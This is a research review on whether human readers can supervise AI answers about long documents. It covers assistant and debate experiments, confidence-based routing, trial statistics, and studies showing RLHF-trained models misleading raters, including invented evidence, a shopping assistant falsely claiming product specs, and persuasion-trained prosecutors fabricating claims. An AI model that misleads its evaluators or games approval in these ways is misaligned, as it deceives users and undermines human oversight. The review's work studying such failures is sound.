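Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which could have taught them when to trust the assistant. Real supervisors don't get this feedback. The feedback seems to have made little difference, since accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 points between the first and second halves of the assisted work. Every participant also did the assisted questions first, so practice would have favored the unaided condition and tiredness the assisted one.

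Readers' average confidence rose from 38% without the assistant to 75% with it. On average the rise was justified, because accuracy rose from 49% to 77%. The combined answers are more worrying because they reached the highest possible confidence on 89 of the 100 questions, but only 88% of those answers were right. About 11 of the 14 mistakes were therefore made with full confidence, and sending only the doubtful answers to a second reader would have caught about three errors.

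### Skilled questioning or selective deference

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data from this experiment and a repeat of it to find out whether participants had really learned to catch the model's errors. Bowman and colleagues had also used a second question set, MMLU, made up of multiple-choice exam questions in subjects such as law and history. Participants with the assistant got 75% of those right, compared with 57% for participants alone and 66% for the model at its best.

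On the exam questions, participants sent more messages on average when their final answer was wrong (5.6) than when it was right (4.5), and the gap was wider in the repeat. Recchia and colleagues suggest that participants may have simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's answer.

That strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person never evaluates the model's answers. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of about 55. The model gets 65% right, both on the questions the person knows and on the others. If the person keeps the 40 known answers and copies the model on the other 60, the score is 79. The advantage over the model disappears if the model's 65 correct answers include all 40 that the person knows. The evidence for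 this explanation is indirect, since people may also have longer conversations when a question is hard.

The pattern did not appear for the stories. Participants sent about 4.5 messages per question whether they were right or wrong, and the repeat also showed no significant difference. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation doesn't account for the gain on QuALITY, where people may have contributed other skills. Readers are unlikely to already know the plot of an obscure story, but they can look up what the assistant tells them. The reanalysis therefore weakens the result for exam questions much more than for long texts.

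### Questions that readers cannot check

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants knew little about the topics and had no source to search, including the internet. They gave 192 people four two-choice questions each, about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants could question OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. When asked directly, the model had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. The instructions included the questioning techniques that had seemed to work in 2022.

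Participants were 55% accurate before talking to the model and 71% accurate afterward, significantly below the model's 75%. They gave the right answer to 72 of the 192 questions the model got wrong. Their overall score implies that they gave the wrong answer to about 103 of the 576 it got right.

In 20 of the 72 successes, the model gave the correct answer this time, so participants deserve little credit for those. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. Recchia and colleagues expect that looking for contradictions will fail against a model that is consistently wrong or skilled at deception.

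Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They were 73% accurate, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they moved less toward the model's answer, and they were clearly more accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers had not planned that last comparison, so another study needs to repeat it. Designers can still try this easily, because asking an assistant for the best case for each option takes one extra message.

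In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each checked GPT-4's answers to 48 questions online, spending about 20 minutes per question, or about 1,700 hours in total. The model was again right 75% of the time, and the freelancers ended up 73% to 74% accurate, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Their research raised their confidence even in wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that confirming any of the claims leading up to a conclusion made people surer of it, even if the error lay elsewhere.

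Ten more people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they were also 73% accurate on average. Two of them got 90% and 88% right, better than any of the 106 participants who had seen the model's answers, and two others got 50% and 58%. A group of ten is too small to show that seeing the answer makes good researchers less accurate, but the possibility is worth testing properly.

### When a reader improves on the model

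Accepting every answer the model gives takes no reading time, so it is the natural baseline for any procedure with an assistant. A reader improves on it only by correcting more wrong answers than they spoil right ones:

accuracy with the reader = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Here a is the model's accuracy, s is the share of its right answers that the reader changes to wrong ones, and c is the share of its wrong answers that the reader corrects. In the experiment with 192 people, a was 75%, s was about 18% and c was 37.5%, which gives a reader accuracy of 71%.

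As models improve, readers have fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. When a model is 60% accurate, a reader who corrects 37.5% of its errors does worse than the model alone if they also spoil more than 25% of its right answers. That limit falls to 12.5% when the model is 75% accurate, and to below 4% at 91%, GPT-4o's score on QuALITY.

In *HoT* (2025), 63 students checked AI answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions. Half of the answers were wrong, and the supporting facts were highlighted. The students spent about 47 seconds on each answer and judged 84% of the right ones correctly but only 55% of the wrong ones. If a model were right 90% of the time and readers kept the same error rates, about 82% of their verdicts would be correct, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer. They would still catch more than half of the errors, which might be worth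 the false alarms if an error is very serious and someone can review the rejected answers.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever of the two was better alone. When people were better than the AI, people with AI scored 0.46 higher than people alone, but when the AI was better, they scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone.

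One team tested people on different tasks, using the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each. People alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and with the AI they reached 69%, which was still less than the AI alone. When identifying birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when the AI is wrong.

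The story experiment is an exception to this pattern. Its readers were much less accurate than the model when they worked alone, but with its help they did better than the model did by itself. This is probably because they could still judge a passage well under the time limit once they had found it, and the assistant helped them find the evidence, which they did poorly on their own.

Newer AI has not changed the average result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected experiments with generative AI from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Combinations did better when people and the AI handled different parts of a task, but those studies may also have differed in other ways. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples,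 so individual figures may be wrong.

Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in that collection included the score of the AI working alone, so most experiments on working with AI can't show whether the person was needed.

### Giving people only the doubtful cases

A designer can accept the answers the model is confident about and have readers review only the rest. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this with 1,918 AI-written sentences. Their fact-checking model correctly classified 87.7% of them as accurate or inaccurate, compared with 75.1% for individual people and 80.6% for a majority vote. They measured the model's confidence by running it 50 times and counting how often it gave the same verdict.

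Overall accuracy rose to 89.3% when people's majority verdicts replaced the model's on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the model's search results and quoted evidence, but not its verdict. People had to check only 15% of the sentences, and the number of errors fell by more than a quarter. The researchers picked the confidence threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on a new set.

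When only a model's less confident answers are routed to people, nobody checks the ones it is confidently wrong about. The published percentages imply that the model made about 236 errors, about 125 of which were in answers that people never saw. Checking a random sample of the confident answers would at least show how common such errors are.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried assistance and routing on a wider range of tasks. Their 416 participants judged 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe or whether a model was lying. A panel of three people was right on 62.5% of the items and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. On 12.7% of the items, people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so accuracy would have been 78% if the better answer had always been chosen.

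None of the methods tested came close to that on average. One form of assistance showed people up to three possible answers from Sonnet, in random order, each with a short rationale. The panels' overall accuracy barely changed, but it fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on the items Sonnet got wrong and rose by 7 points on the items Sonnet got right. People with the assistance had started to make the model's mistakes. Because of how the researchers assigned participants to conditions, the study doesn't prove that the assistance caused the drop, though the drop is large.

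Routing by confidence didn't solve the problem either. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence measure and type of assistance. Even when the best routing rule was chosen afterward for each combination, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the people or the model, whichever was more accurate. Jain and colleagues had a model whose confidence closely tracked its accuracy, and a single well-defined task. Designers should check for both conditions before relying on routing.

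Jain and colleagues give two reasons besides accuracy to keep a person involved. A capable model might deliberately sabotage its own ratings, and on some questions people's preferences are themselves the standard. But a reader who usually agrees with the model offers little protection against sabotage. For this purpose, evidence that readers catch a reasonable share of wrong answers matters more than a high overall score.

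### When to open the assistant

Readers who get an answer early may read less themselves. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026) reports an experiment that varied how much time people had to write from a set of documents and when they could use a language model. People who began without the model opened many more documents when they had enough time than when they were rushed, but people who had it from the start opened hardly any more. Under the short limit, however, 38% of the people who got the model late could not use it effectively, whereas people who had it early mostly asked it to summarize the documents.

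The right order therefore depends on the time available. A reader with only a few minutes for a long text needs the assistant immediately and should ask where the evidence is before asking for an answer. Some of Bowman and colleagues' participants similarly asked for facts and definitions first on the exam questions, so that a wrong answer would not influence them. Readers with more time can write down a provisional judgment before they open the assistant. This also gives the organization a record of how often the assistant led them to change a right answer to a wrong one.

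A trial of letting readers question an AI assistant should score the readers without the assistant, the assistant alone, and the readers with the assistant, all on the same questions. It should report the last score separately for questions the assistant gets right and questions it gets wrong. The readers' score on the questions it gets wrong shows whether they are supervising the assistant or just agreeing with it. Because a strong assistant makes few mistakes, the trial has to include enough questions that the assistant is known to get wrong, or that score will be based on only a few cases.

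## When the answer was trained to win approval

RLHF can teach a model to repeat the mistakes that raters approve, so the mistakes that remain may be unusually hard to notice. Wen and colleagues tested this by showing readers a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

### Readers' errors before and after training

The researchers trained Llama-2-7B, a small model that Meta released in 2023, to imitate answers and arguments from the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues. They then applied RLHF in two separate runs, each with a different reward model. One reward model predicted ratings that Khan and colleagues had collected for arguments about QuALITY stories. The other predicted the preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from two AI models.

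Wen and colleagues hired 45 people and dropped those who did badly in a practice round, especially those who simply agreed with the model. The 35 who remained were therefore probably more careful than average readers. They judged the model's answers to 250 questions, with three minutes and the whole story for each. They didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF, and nobody judged the same question twice.

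| | Reward from story ratings: before / after | Reward from general preferences: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that were mistaken | 42.9% / 58.5% | 40.8% / 48.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% / 65.1% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Change in the share of all answers accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points |

RLHF barely changed how often the model was right, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. After the run with story ratings, readers were right only 41.5% of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random.

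The figures for how often readers accepted wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. Each question had two options, so the model must have chosen the same wrong one both times, and readers were judging different arguments for the same mistake. This restriction makes the comparison cleaner but leaves only roughly 100 questions in each run, so the true rise could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 37 points.

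The other rows of the table allow a rough check that covers all the wrong answers. Accepting one more wrong answer adds an approval and a mistake, while accepting one more right answer adds an approval and removes a mistake. With general preferences, 100 answers got 9.4 more approvals and 7.4 more mistaken judgments, so readers must have accepted about 8.4 more wrong answers and one more right answer. With story ratings, they accepted about 10.8 more wrong answers and 4.8 fewer right ones. If half the model's answers were wrong throughout, acceptance of wrong answers rose by about 17 points in the first case and 22 in the second. The restriction to shared mistakes therefore doesn't explain the result. Readers also didn't just become more trusting, because then they would have accepted many more right answers too.

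Error rates rose for 71% of readers in the run with story ratings and 76% in the run with general preferences, so the effect was not due to a few gullible people. Both average increases were statistically significant. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions. The faults they missed were invented or selectively quoted evidence, arguments that consistently defended the wrong option, and subtle mistakes about cause and effect.

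Readers were also more often completely certain that a wrong answer was right when it came from the model trained with RLHF, although Wen and colleagues warn against treating these confidence ratings as true probabilities.

Another run rewarded the model for choosing the correct option rather than for scoring well with a reward model. The model became more accurate, and readers' acceptance of its wrong answers rose much less than with the reward model. This suggests that the choice of reward matters, but the comparison is imperfect because this run did not reward good explanations. The model's arguments were therefore generally unconvincing, and readers often replied that they were unsure, which counted as not accepting the answer.

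No group in the experiment had the story without an argument, so the results can't show whether people would have done better by ignoring the model. They might have, since readers with only the story did better in the 90-second experiment by Parrish and colleagues, though that experiment used different questions and readers.

### The objection to the training

Wen and colleagues described their training as a standard RLHF procedure. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025), a critique presented at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. They had planned to build on the experiment and found two problems in its code.

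First, the model in training received fewer than 500 tokens (words or parts of words) of each story, about a tenth of the average story, because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough information to settle the question. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% did not.

The second problem is that the reward models received the question, the options and the model's answer with its argument, but none of the story. An appendix to the original paper lists these inputs, but the paper never discusses the omission.

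Under these conditions, the model could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model had no text to check it against. Almost the only way to earn more reward was to change how the argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others, so many of its arguments must have defended a choice that had nothing to do with the story.

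They then repaired the run with general preferences. They gave both the model and the reward model the full story and replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts. They also instructed the model to reason before answering. Accuracy now rose with the reward, from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to 50%.

Another run kept the new model and instructions but removed the full stories again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, which confirms that the missing text had prevented the model from improving. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the small decline in the original run probably had another cause, such as the older model or its instructions. Chandna and colleagues attribute the original failure entirely to the missing text, which is a stronger claim than this comparison supports.

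They did not repair the run with story ratings, though its reward model had the same gap. The repaired model was still wrong 28% of the time. Because they did not repeat the human part of the experiment, the most important result for a reader is missing, which is whether people would find those wrong answers more or less convincing than before.

Suppose readers accepted 70% of the model's wrong answers after the repaired training. They would approve about 20 wrong answers in every 100 answers they judged. If the model were wrong 51% of the time, as it was before that training, and readers accepted 47% of its wrong answers, they would approve about 24. More accurate answers can therefore reduce the number of errors that readers approve, even when each remaining error is harder to catch. But a reader deciding whether to trust a particular answer would still be less likely to spot a mistake.

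### Which claims survive

The original team replied that the flawed supervision was deliberate. They argued that readers who are short of time can't check a long text for every answer, so a reward model without the text is a reasonable stand-in for them. Shortening the input is also common, they said, because many companies lack the computing power of the largest AI developers. They also pointed out that they had never told the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for doing so.

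The critique concerns how the model came to write its arguments, so it doesn't undermine the finding about readers. A convincing argument for a wrong answer is equally hard to reject wherever it came from. Readers who had the whole story and three minutes to search it accepted the same wrong answers far more often when the model arguing for them had been trained with RLHF. But the experiment covered only one kind of question and one small model, and it can't show whether ten minutes would have been enough to protect readers.

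The claim about ordinary training is much weaker. A developer who wants correct answers about a document would normally give the model the document. The experiment shows what can happen when the model usually lacks the information needed to answer and the reward model can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. That is a realistic risk when, for instance, a model answers from search results that don't contain the answer, but it isn't typical of RLHF.

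The comparison with hurried raters is only partly convincing. A person with three minutes can look up a name or check whether a quotation is genuine, and a reward model without the story can do neither. The raters in the experiment by Khan and colleagues had not seen the stories either, but software marked the exact quotations for them. Wen and colleagues trained a reward model on those ratings without giving it a similar check, so it had less information than the raters did.

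The size of the effect is also in doubt. Chandna and colleagues think the problems in the code probably inflated it substantially, and a designer shouldn't use the 24-point rise to predict what a commercial model would do. But they consider it clear that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that training on users' feedback has already produced misleading behavior in commercial systems.

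### Models that know the facts

No published experiment appears to have repeated the human part with repaired training. Several newer studies help answer the narrower question of whether a model becomes misleading only when it lacks the information to be right.

In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an AI shopping assistant had complete information about three products, including any gaps in their specifications, while customers had to ask it about the features. The researchers trained one version on ratings given at the end of the conversation and another on ratings given after the rater had learned how the purchase turned out. An AI model gave the ratings in both cases. The researchers tested both versions with 200 people.

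| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Their rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Customers couldn't tell the two assistants apart until they found out whether the product met their needs. In one example, the assistant trained on immediate ratings falsely stated that two televisions had the resolution the customer wanted. The rater's ignorance seems to have been enough to cause this error, since the assistant itself had the correct specifications.

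Compared with the story experiment, this is stronger evidence that ordinary approval can reward misleading answers, because the model could have earned good ratings honestly. It is less informative about reading, since customers had no document to check. The human test also compared two trained assistants but not the untrained one, so it doesn't show how much training on immediate ratings worsened the assistant.

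In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models act as prosecutors in historical trials. Each model received the full list of evidence and was rewarded for making an AI juror more confident of guilt. When the juror was initially skeptical, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. This is a more extreme case than RLHF because the models were rewarded only for persuasion. No people took part in the study.

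Evidence from human listeners comes mostly from politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK discuss political issues with AI models. In some conversations, the researchers used a reward model trained on earlier changes of opinion to pick the most promising of at least 12 possible replies. This moved opinions a further 2.3 points on a 100-point scale with open models, and about 0.6 points with commercial ones. Across the experiments, methods that made the models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

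By contrast, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments had almost no effect beyond that of simply training it on persuasive arguments. In the study, 835 people read AI-written texts on ten political questions. The preference training used a fixed set of existing arguments, so the model may have had little opportunity to learn what works by trial and error. Like the UK experiments, the study measured changes of opinion, not how often readers would accept a wrong answer about a text.

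Together, these studies make it unlikely that misleading arguments arise only from shortened inputs. The studies don't show how often such arguments would mislead readers of long documents.

### Retesting an aid on approved answers

A summary, critique or set of excerpts may help readers judge ordinary answers but not answers trained to win approval. Wen and colleagues note that most studies of these aids haven't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They name the 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues as an exception, although people, not a trained model, wrote its misleading summaries.

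An organization should therefore repeat any successful trial with material that training or selection has made more convincing. The best comparison pairs the same wrong answer with two arguments, one written before the training and one after. As in any trial of an aid, some readers should work without the aid, and some answers should be right.

Many organizations buy their models and don't have a version from before RLHF. They can approximate the effect of RLHF by generating a dozen or more arguments for each wrong answer and keeping the one that a rating model scores highest, much as Khan and colleagues did for their debaters. Selection is cheaper than training, but probably produces a milder test.

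The results should give the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that readers accept, separately from overall accuracy. In the run with general preferences, readers' overall error rate rose by 7 points while their false positive rate rose by more than 23. The gap is wider when most answers are right. If only one answer in ten is wrong, a 24-point rise in the false positive rate adds 2.4 points to the overall error rate, which a small trial would probably miss. Detecting a rise in false positives from 45% to 60% takes about 170 judgments of wrong answers in each condition.

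In the story experiment, an argument about open-access publishing contained invented statistics, and a reader cited them as a reason to agree with it. An automatic check of quotations would flag many such inventions, but it would miss true statements that give a false impression. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF made such misleading statements more common, even as the share of responses with a perfect rating rose above 80%.

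If an AI model checks the answer, it should not be the model that wrote it, and preferably not one that has been through the same training. Wei and colleagues asked their models whether claims the models had made up were true. The models became worse at recognizing made-up claims as training went on, although any given version more easily recognized claims made up later in training.

Developers can also change what they reward. Liang and colleagues' results suggest collecting ratings after raters know the outcome. For a long text, that would mean first telling raters what careful readers of the whole document had concluded. Another approach is to train a model to write solutions that a smaller model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), people also judged such solutions correctly more often. Rewarding solutions only for being correct made them hard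 to evaluate for people with little time, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily easier to supervise.

Buyers usually can't see which of these methods a supplier has used. They should repeat the trial after each model update, since the update may include new training on users' approval.

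## Comparing the results and calculating what a method saves

The experiments differ in how many answer options readers had, which baselines the researchers measured and how many judgments they collected, so comparing their raw accuracies is misleading. A few short calculations remove much of the problem.

### Correcting for guessing

In Bowman et al., readers with five minutes and no assistant answered 48.6% of the questions correctly. In Parrish et al., readers with 90 seconds and no excerpts answered 68.0% correctly. The higher score doesn't show that the second group was better informed, because those readers chose between two options and the first group chose among four.

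Suppose a reader knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly on the rest. Then:

accuracy = k + (1 − k) × chance level

k = (accuracy − chance level) ÷ (1 − chance level)

A score of 48.6% with four options gives a *k* of (0.486 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.31. A score of 68.0% with two options gives (0.68 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or 0.36, so the gap between them shrinks from 19 points to 5.

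The correction also changes the relative size of the gains. The assistant raised accuracy by 28.2 points and the excerpts by 5.3, a ratio of more than five to one. In *k*, the gains are 0.38 and 0.11, a ratio of about three and a half to one.

Real readers don't guess blindly. If we replace the chance level with the 43.3% that Pang and colleagues' language model scored without the text, the 48.6% score gives a *k* of only 0.09. If we use the 60% that Khan and colleagues' readers scored without any text, the 68.0% score gives 0.20. Neither substitute is exact, since the first comes from a model and the second from different questions, but they suggest that the simple correction greatly overstates how much hurried readers learn from the text.

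A negative *k* means that something misled the readers. After the RLHF run with story ratings, Wen and colleagues' readers were right 41.5% of the time, which gives a *k* of −0.17.

Relevance judgments need a different correction, because "relevant" and "not relevant" are rarely equally common verdicts. In SUMMAC's ad hoc task, analysts who had the full article agreed with the reference answers on 66% of decisions. Marking every article relevant without reading it would have matched them on 64%. The formula for agreement beyond chance, used above for grant panels, gives about 0.34 for full articles, 0.30 for the longer summaries and 0.22 for the 10% summaries. Agreement beyond chance therefore fell by about a tenth with the longer summaries and about a third with the 10% summaries. The F-scores that Mani and colleagues published show losses of only 5% and 21%. The chance-corrected figures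 are rough because the published counts are rounded.

### The share of the gap closed

Correcting for guessing doesn't show how much of the accuracy lost to a time limit an aid restores. That takes the timed and untimed baselines. For Bowman and colleagues' assistant:

(76.8 − 48.6) ÷ (93.5 − 48.6) = 28.2 ÷ 44.9 = 0.63

The number of answer options makes no difference here, because the correction for guessing would divide the top and bottom by the same amount.

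The 93.5% is the score of a panel of three, though. If the comparison is instead with a single untimed reader, estimated to score 85% to 91%, the assistant closed 0.67 to 0.77 of the gap. The alternative is to use combined answers throughout: four readers' combined answers scored 50.0% without the assistant and 86.0% with it, so the assistant closed 0.83 of the gap to the panel.

Sampling error matters more than the choice between these versions. Bowman and colleagues based each score on 100 questions. If four readers' answers to the same question count as one observation, the true value behind the 0.63 could be from about 0.4 to 0.8.

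Most of the other experiments lack a baseline needed for this calculation. In the table, the SUMMAC accuracies and the figures for Wen and colleagues are calculated from published counts or error rates. The scores for two-round debate exclude abstentions and come from the first payment scheme.

| Study | Text length | Time limit | Options | Comparison condition | With the aid or change | Share of the gap closed |
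|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mani and colleagues (SUMMAC, ad hoc) | 300 to 2,700 words | None reported | 2 | Full article: 66% | Summary of any length instead: 64% | No timed baseline |
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | About 5,000 words | 90 seconds | 2 | Story: 68.0% | Story and excerpts: 73.3%; arguments added: 71.7% | No untimed baseline |
| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | About 5,000 words | 5 minutes per judgment | 2, or abstain | Story and excerpts: 81% | Arguments and counter-arguments added: 78% | Neither baseline |
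| Bowman and colleagues | About 5,000 words | 5 minutes | 4 | Story: 48.6% | Story and assistant: 76.8% | 63% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | About 5,000 words, hidden | None | 2 | One consultant: 74% | Debate: 84% | 80%, measured from an assumed 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | About 5,000 words, hidden | None | 2 | Question only: 60%; one consultant: 78% | Debate: 88% | 70% to 97%, measured from no text |
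| Wen and colleagues, story ratings | About 5,000 words | 3 minutes | 2 | Story and argument from before RLHF: 57% | Story and argument from after RLHF: 42% | No score without an argument |

The range for Khan and colleagues is wide because they did not test human readers with the full story. They took their ceiling of 89% from readers' accuracy on Pang and colleagues' hard questions, but expected the true ceiling to be higher because they had kept only questions that every untimed reader answered correctly. Debate closed 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89%, and 70% if it is 100%.

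Their floor also differs from Bowman and colleagues' because it comes from people who had no text, not people who skimmed it. Suppose the ceiling is 95% and readers who skim the story get 75%. Debate would then close 80% of the gap measured from readers without the text, but only 65% of the gap from skimmers. The 65% figure is the relevant one for a designer whose readers can open the document.

The last row doesn't measure the effect of ordinary RLHF. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* found serious faults in the training, though readers did have difficulty rejecting the resulting arguments.

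### Hours saved for each extra error

Whether a shortcut is worthwhile depends on how much time it saves per added mistake. A 5,000-word story takes about 22 minutes to read at 225 words a minute, so a reader who spends five minutes with the assistant saves about 17. Over 100 questions about 100 different stories, the reader saves about 28 hours but makes 8 to 14 more errors, because accuracy falls from 85–91% to 76.8%.

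The assistant therefore saves two to three and a half hours for each extra error. Using it is worthwhile if a typical error takes half an hour to fix, but not if an error means repeating a week's work.

Reading the whole text can be faster than using the assistant when a reader has several questions about it. Pang and colleagues' untimed readers took 50 to 60 minutes to read a text, answer 20 questions and rate each question in three ways. That is three minutes or less per question, compared with up to five for a reader with the assistant. If reading takes 22 minutes of a 55-minute session, the remaining 33 minutes come to about 1.7 minutes per question. Reading the whole text is then faster from about seven questions onward, and it is also more accurate.

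An organization can repeat this calculation with its own figures. The time for the shortcut should include the time spent preparing the condensed material, divided by the number of people who use it, plus any time spent dealing with false alarms.

### Sending doubtful answers to full reading

A mixed procedure uses the shortcut for every question and sends only the doubtful answers to someone who reads the whole text. The result depends on where the errors are:

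new accuracy = old accuracy + share reread × (accuracy of rereading − old accuracy on those answers)

In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, only 11 of the 100 combined answers had less than maximum confidence, and 8 of those 11 (72.7%) were right. If untimed readers reread those 11 stories and get 93.5% right, overall accuracy becomes:

0.86 + 0.11 × (0.935 − 0.727) = 0.883

Overall accuracy rises from 86% to about 88%. Even perfect rereading would raise it only to 89%, because the other 11 errors are among the answers that nobody rereads.

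One person would need about four hours to reread 11 stories. But the 93.5% figure depends on a panel of three, which would take 12 hours in total and correct about two errors. The four original readers spent at most 33 hours on all 100 questions, so the panel adds more than a third to the work.

The calculation assumes that each story has one question, that the doubtful questions are no harder than average, and that the new readers don't see the earlier answer, which might influence them. If the doubtful questions resemble QuALITY's hard subset, on which the panel scored 89.1%, the total stays just below 88%.

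Multiplying the four readers' probabilities helps explain why so few combined answers were doubtful. Suppose each reader gives the same option a 60% probability and divides the remaining 40% equally among the other three options. Each reader then rates the favored option 4.5 times as likely as each rival. After multiplication it is 4.5⁴, or about 410, times as likely, which puts the combined confidence above 99%. That confidence would be justified if the readers' mistakes were independent, but all four had questioned the same model about the same story.

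Routing works better in Khan and colleagues' debates. Readers gave 65% of their answers with at least 75% confidence, and 94% of those answers were correct. Since overall accuracy was 88%, readers must have been right on about 77% of the remaining, doubtful answers. About 8 of every 12 errors were therefore among the doubtful answers, compared with 3 of 14 in the assistant experiment. If a panel rereads the doubtful 35% and gets 89% of them right, overall accuracy rises to about 92%.

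This gain is larger, but rereading 35 stories to correct roughly four errors takes one person about 13 hours, or a panel of three about 39 hours in total. A pilot should therefore measure the share of errors that fall among the doubtful answers and the share of all answers that would need rereading.

### How many judgments a comparison needs

Many of the differences in the table are only a few points. Suppose that readers get 70% right without an aid and 75% with it, and that the designer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5% significance test. The number of independent judgments needed in each condition is:

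n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.1875) ÷ 0.0025 ≈ 1,250

The number of judgments needed rises steeply as the difference between conditions shrinks. Detecting a gain as large as the one from Bowman and colleagues' assistant would take only about 42 independent judgments in each condition. Detecting a difference like the one in Parrish and colleagues' two-round debate experiment, 78% versus 81%, would take about 2,800 in each.

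The same reasoning shows how informative three other null results are. The table treats all judgments as independent, so the true margins are probably wider.

| Comparison | Judgments in each condition | Difference in accuracy | Margin of error | Difference with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues: arguments added to excerpts | About 2,200 and 2,200 | −1.6 points | ±2.6 | 3.8 points |
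| Mani and colleagues: longer summaries instead of full articles | 10,080 and 420 | −2 points | ±4.6 | 6.6 points |
| Michael and colleagues: GPT-4 debate instead of GPT-4 consultancy | 87 and 76 | −2 points | ±12.5 | 18 points |

The first result is strong evidence against a useful benefit, because it is consistent with a gain of only about one point. The last result is very weak evidence, because its margin includes the ten-point advantage that the same researchers found with human debaters. It is therefore not evidence that debate works with human debaters but fails with GPT-4.

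If SUMMAC's analysts had divided their ad hoc judgments equally among full articles and the two kinds of summary, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 2.3 points, rather than 6.6.

Showing that an aid lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points takes about 1,300 judgments per condition if true accuracy is 70% with and without the aid.

Small experiments that find a significant effect tend to overstate its size. Michael and colleagues compared 154 human debates with 96 human consultancies. If the true difference were ten points, an experiment of that size would detect it less than half the time, and only an estimate of roughly ten points or more could count as significant. Khan and colleagues found a similar difference, which makes the result from Michael and colleagues more believable.

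Several readers judging the same question add less information than the same number judging different questions, because a confusing passage tends to mislead all of them. A common adjustment is:

equivalent independent judgments = total judgments ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here *m* is the number of readers per question and *r* is the correlation between their results. With three readers and a correlation of 0.2, chosen only for illustration, the required number of judgments rises from 1,250 to 1,750.

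The number of questions also limits precision, however many readers take part. Khan and colleagues' main test had 953 judgments but only 47 questions. With the same correlation of 0.2, even an unlimited number of readers would measure accuracy in one condition no more precisely than 235 independent judgments (47 ÷ 0.2). The test used the same questions in every condition, which makes the comparison between conditions more precise than this figure suggests, because a hard question lowers the scores in all of them. But 47 questions are a small sample of those that readers might face.

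### A checklist for a new study

- Look for scores from readers with the full text, both with the time limit and without it.
- Compare individuals with individuals and panels with panels.
- Correct for guessing, preferably with the score of people who saw only the questions.
- If readers had an AI model's answer, find the model's score on the same questions.
- When readers approve or reject work, look for the false positive rate, and check whether the wrong answers were as convincing as those expected in practice.
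- Add up the time for preparing, using and checking the aid. Compare it with one full reading divided by the number of questions about that text.
- If the study reports no difference, compare its margin of error with the smallest loss or gain that would change your decision.
- Count the questions and the readers as well as the judgments, and find out whom the researchers excluded.
- Before relying on confidence to select answers for rereading, find out how many errors readers made when they were sure.
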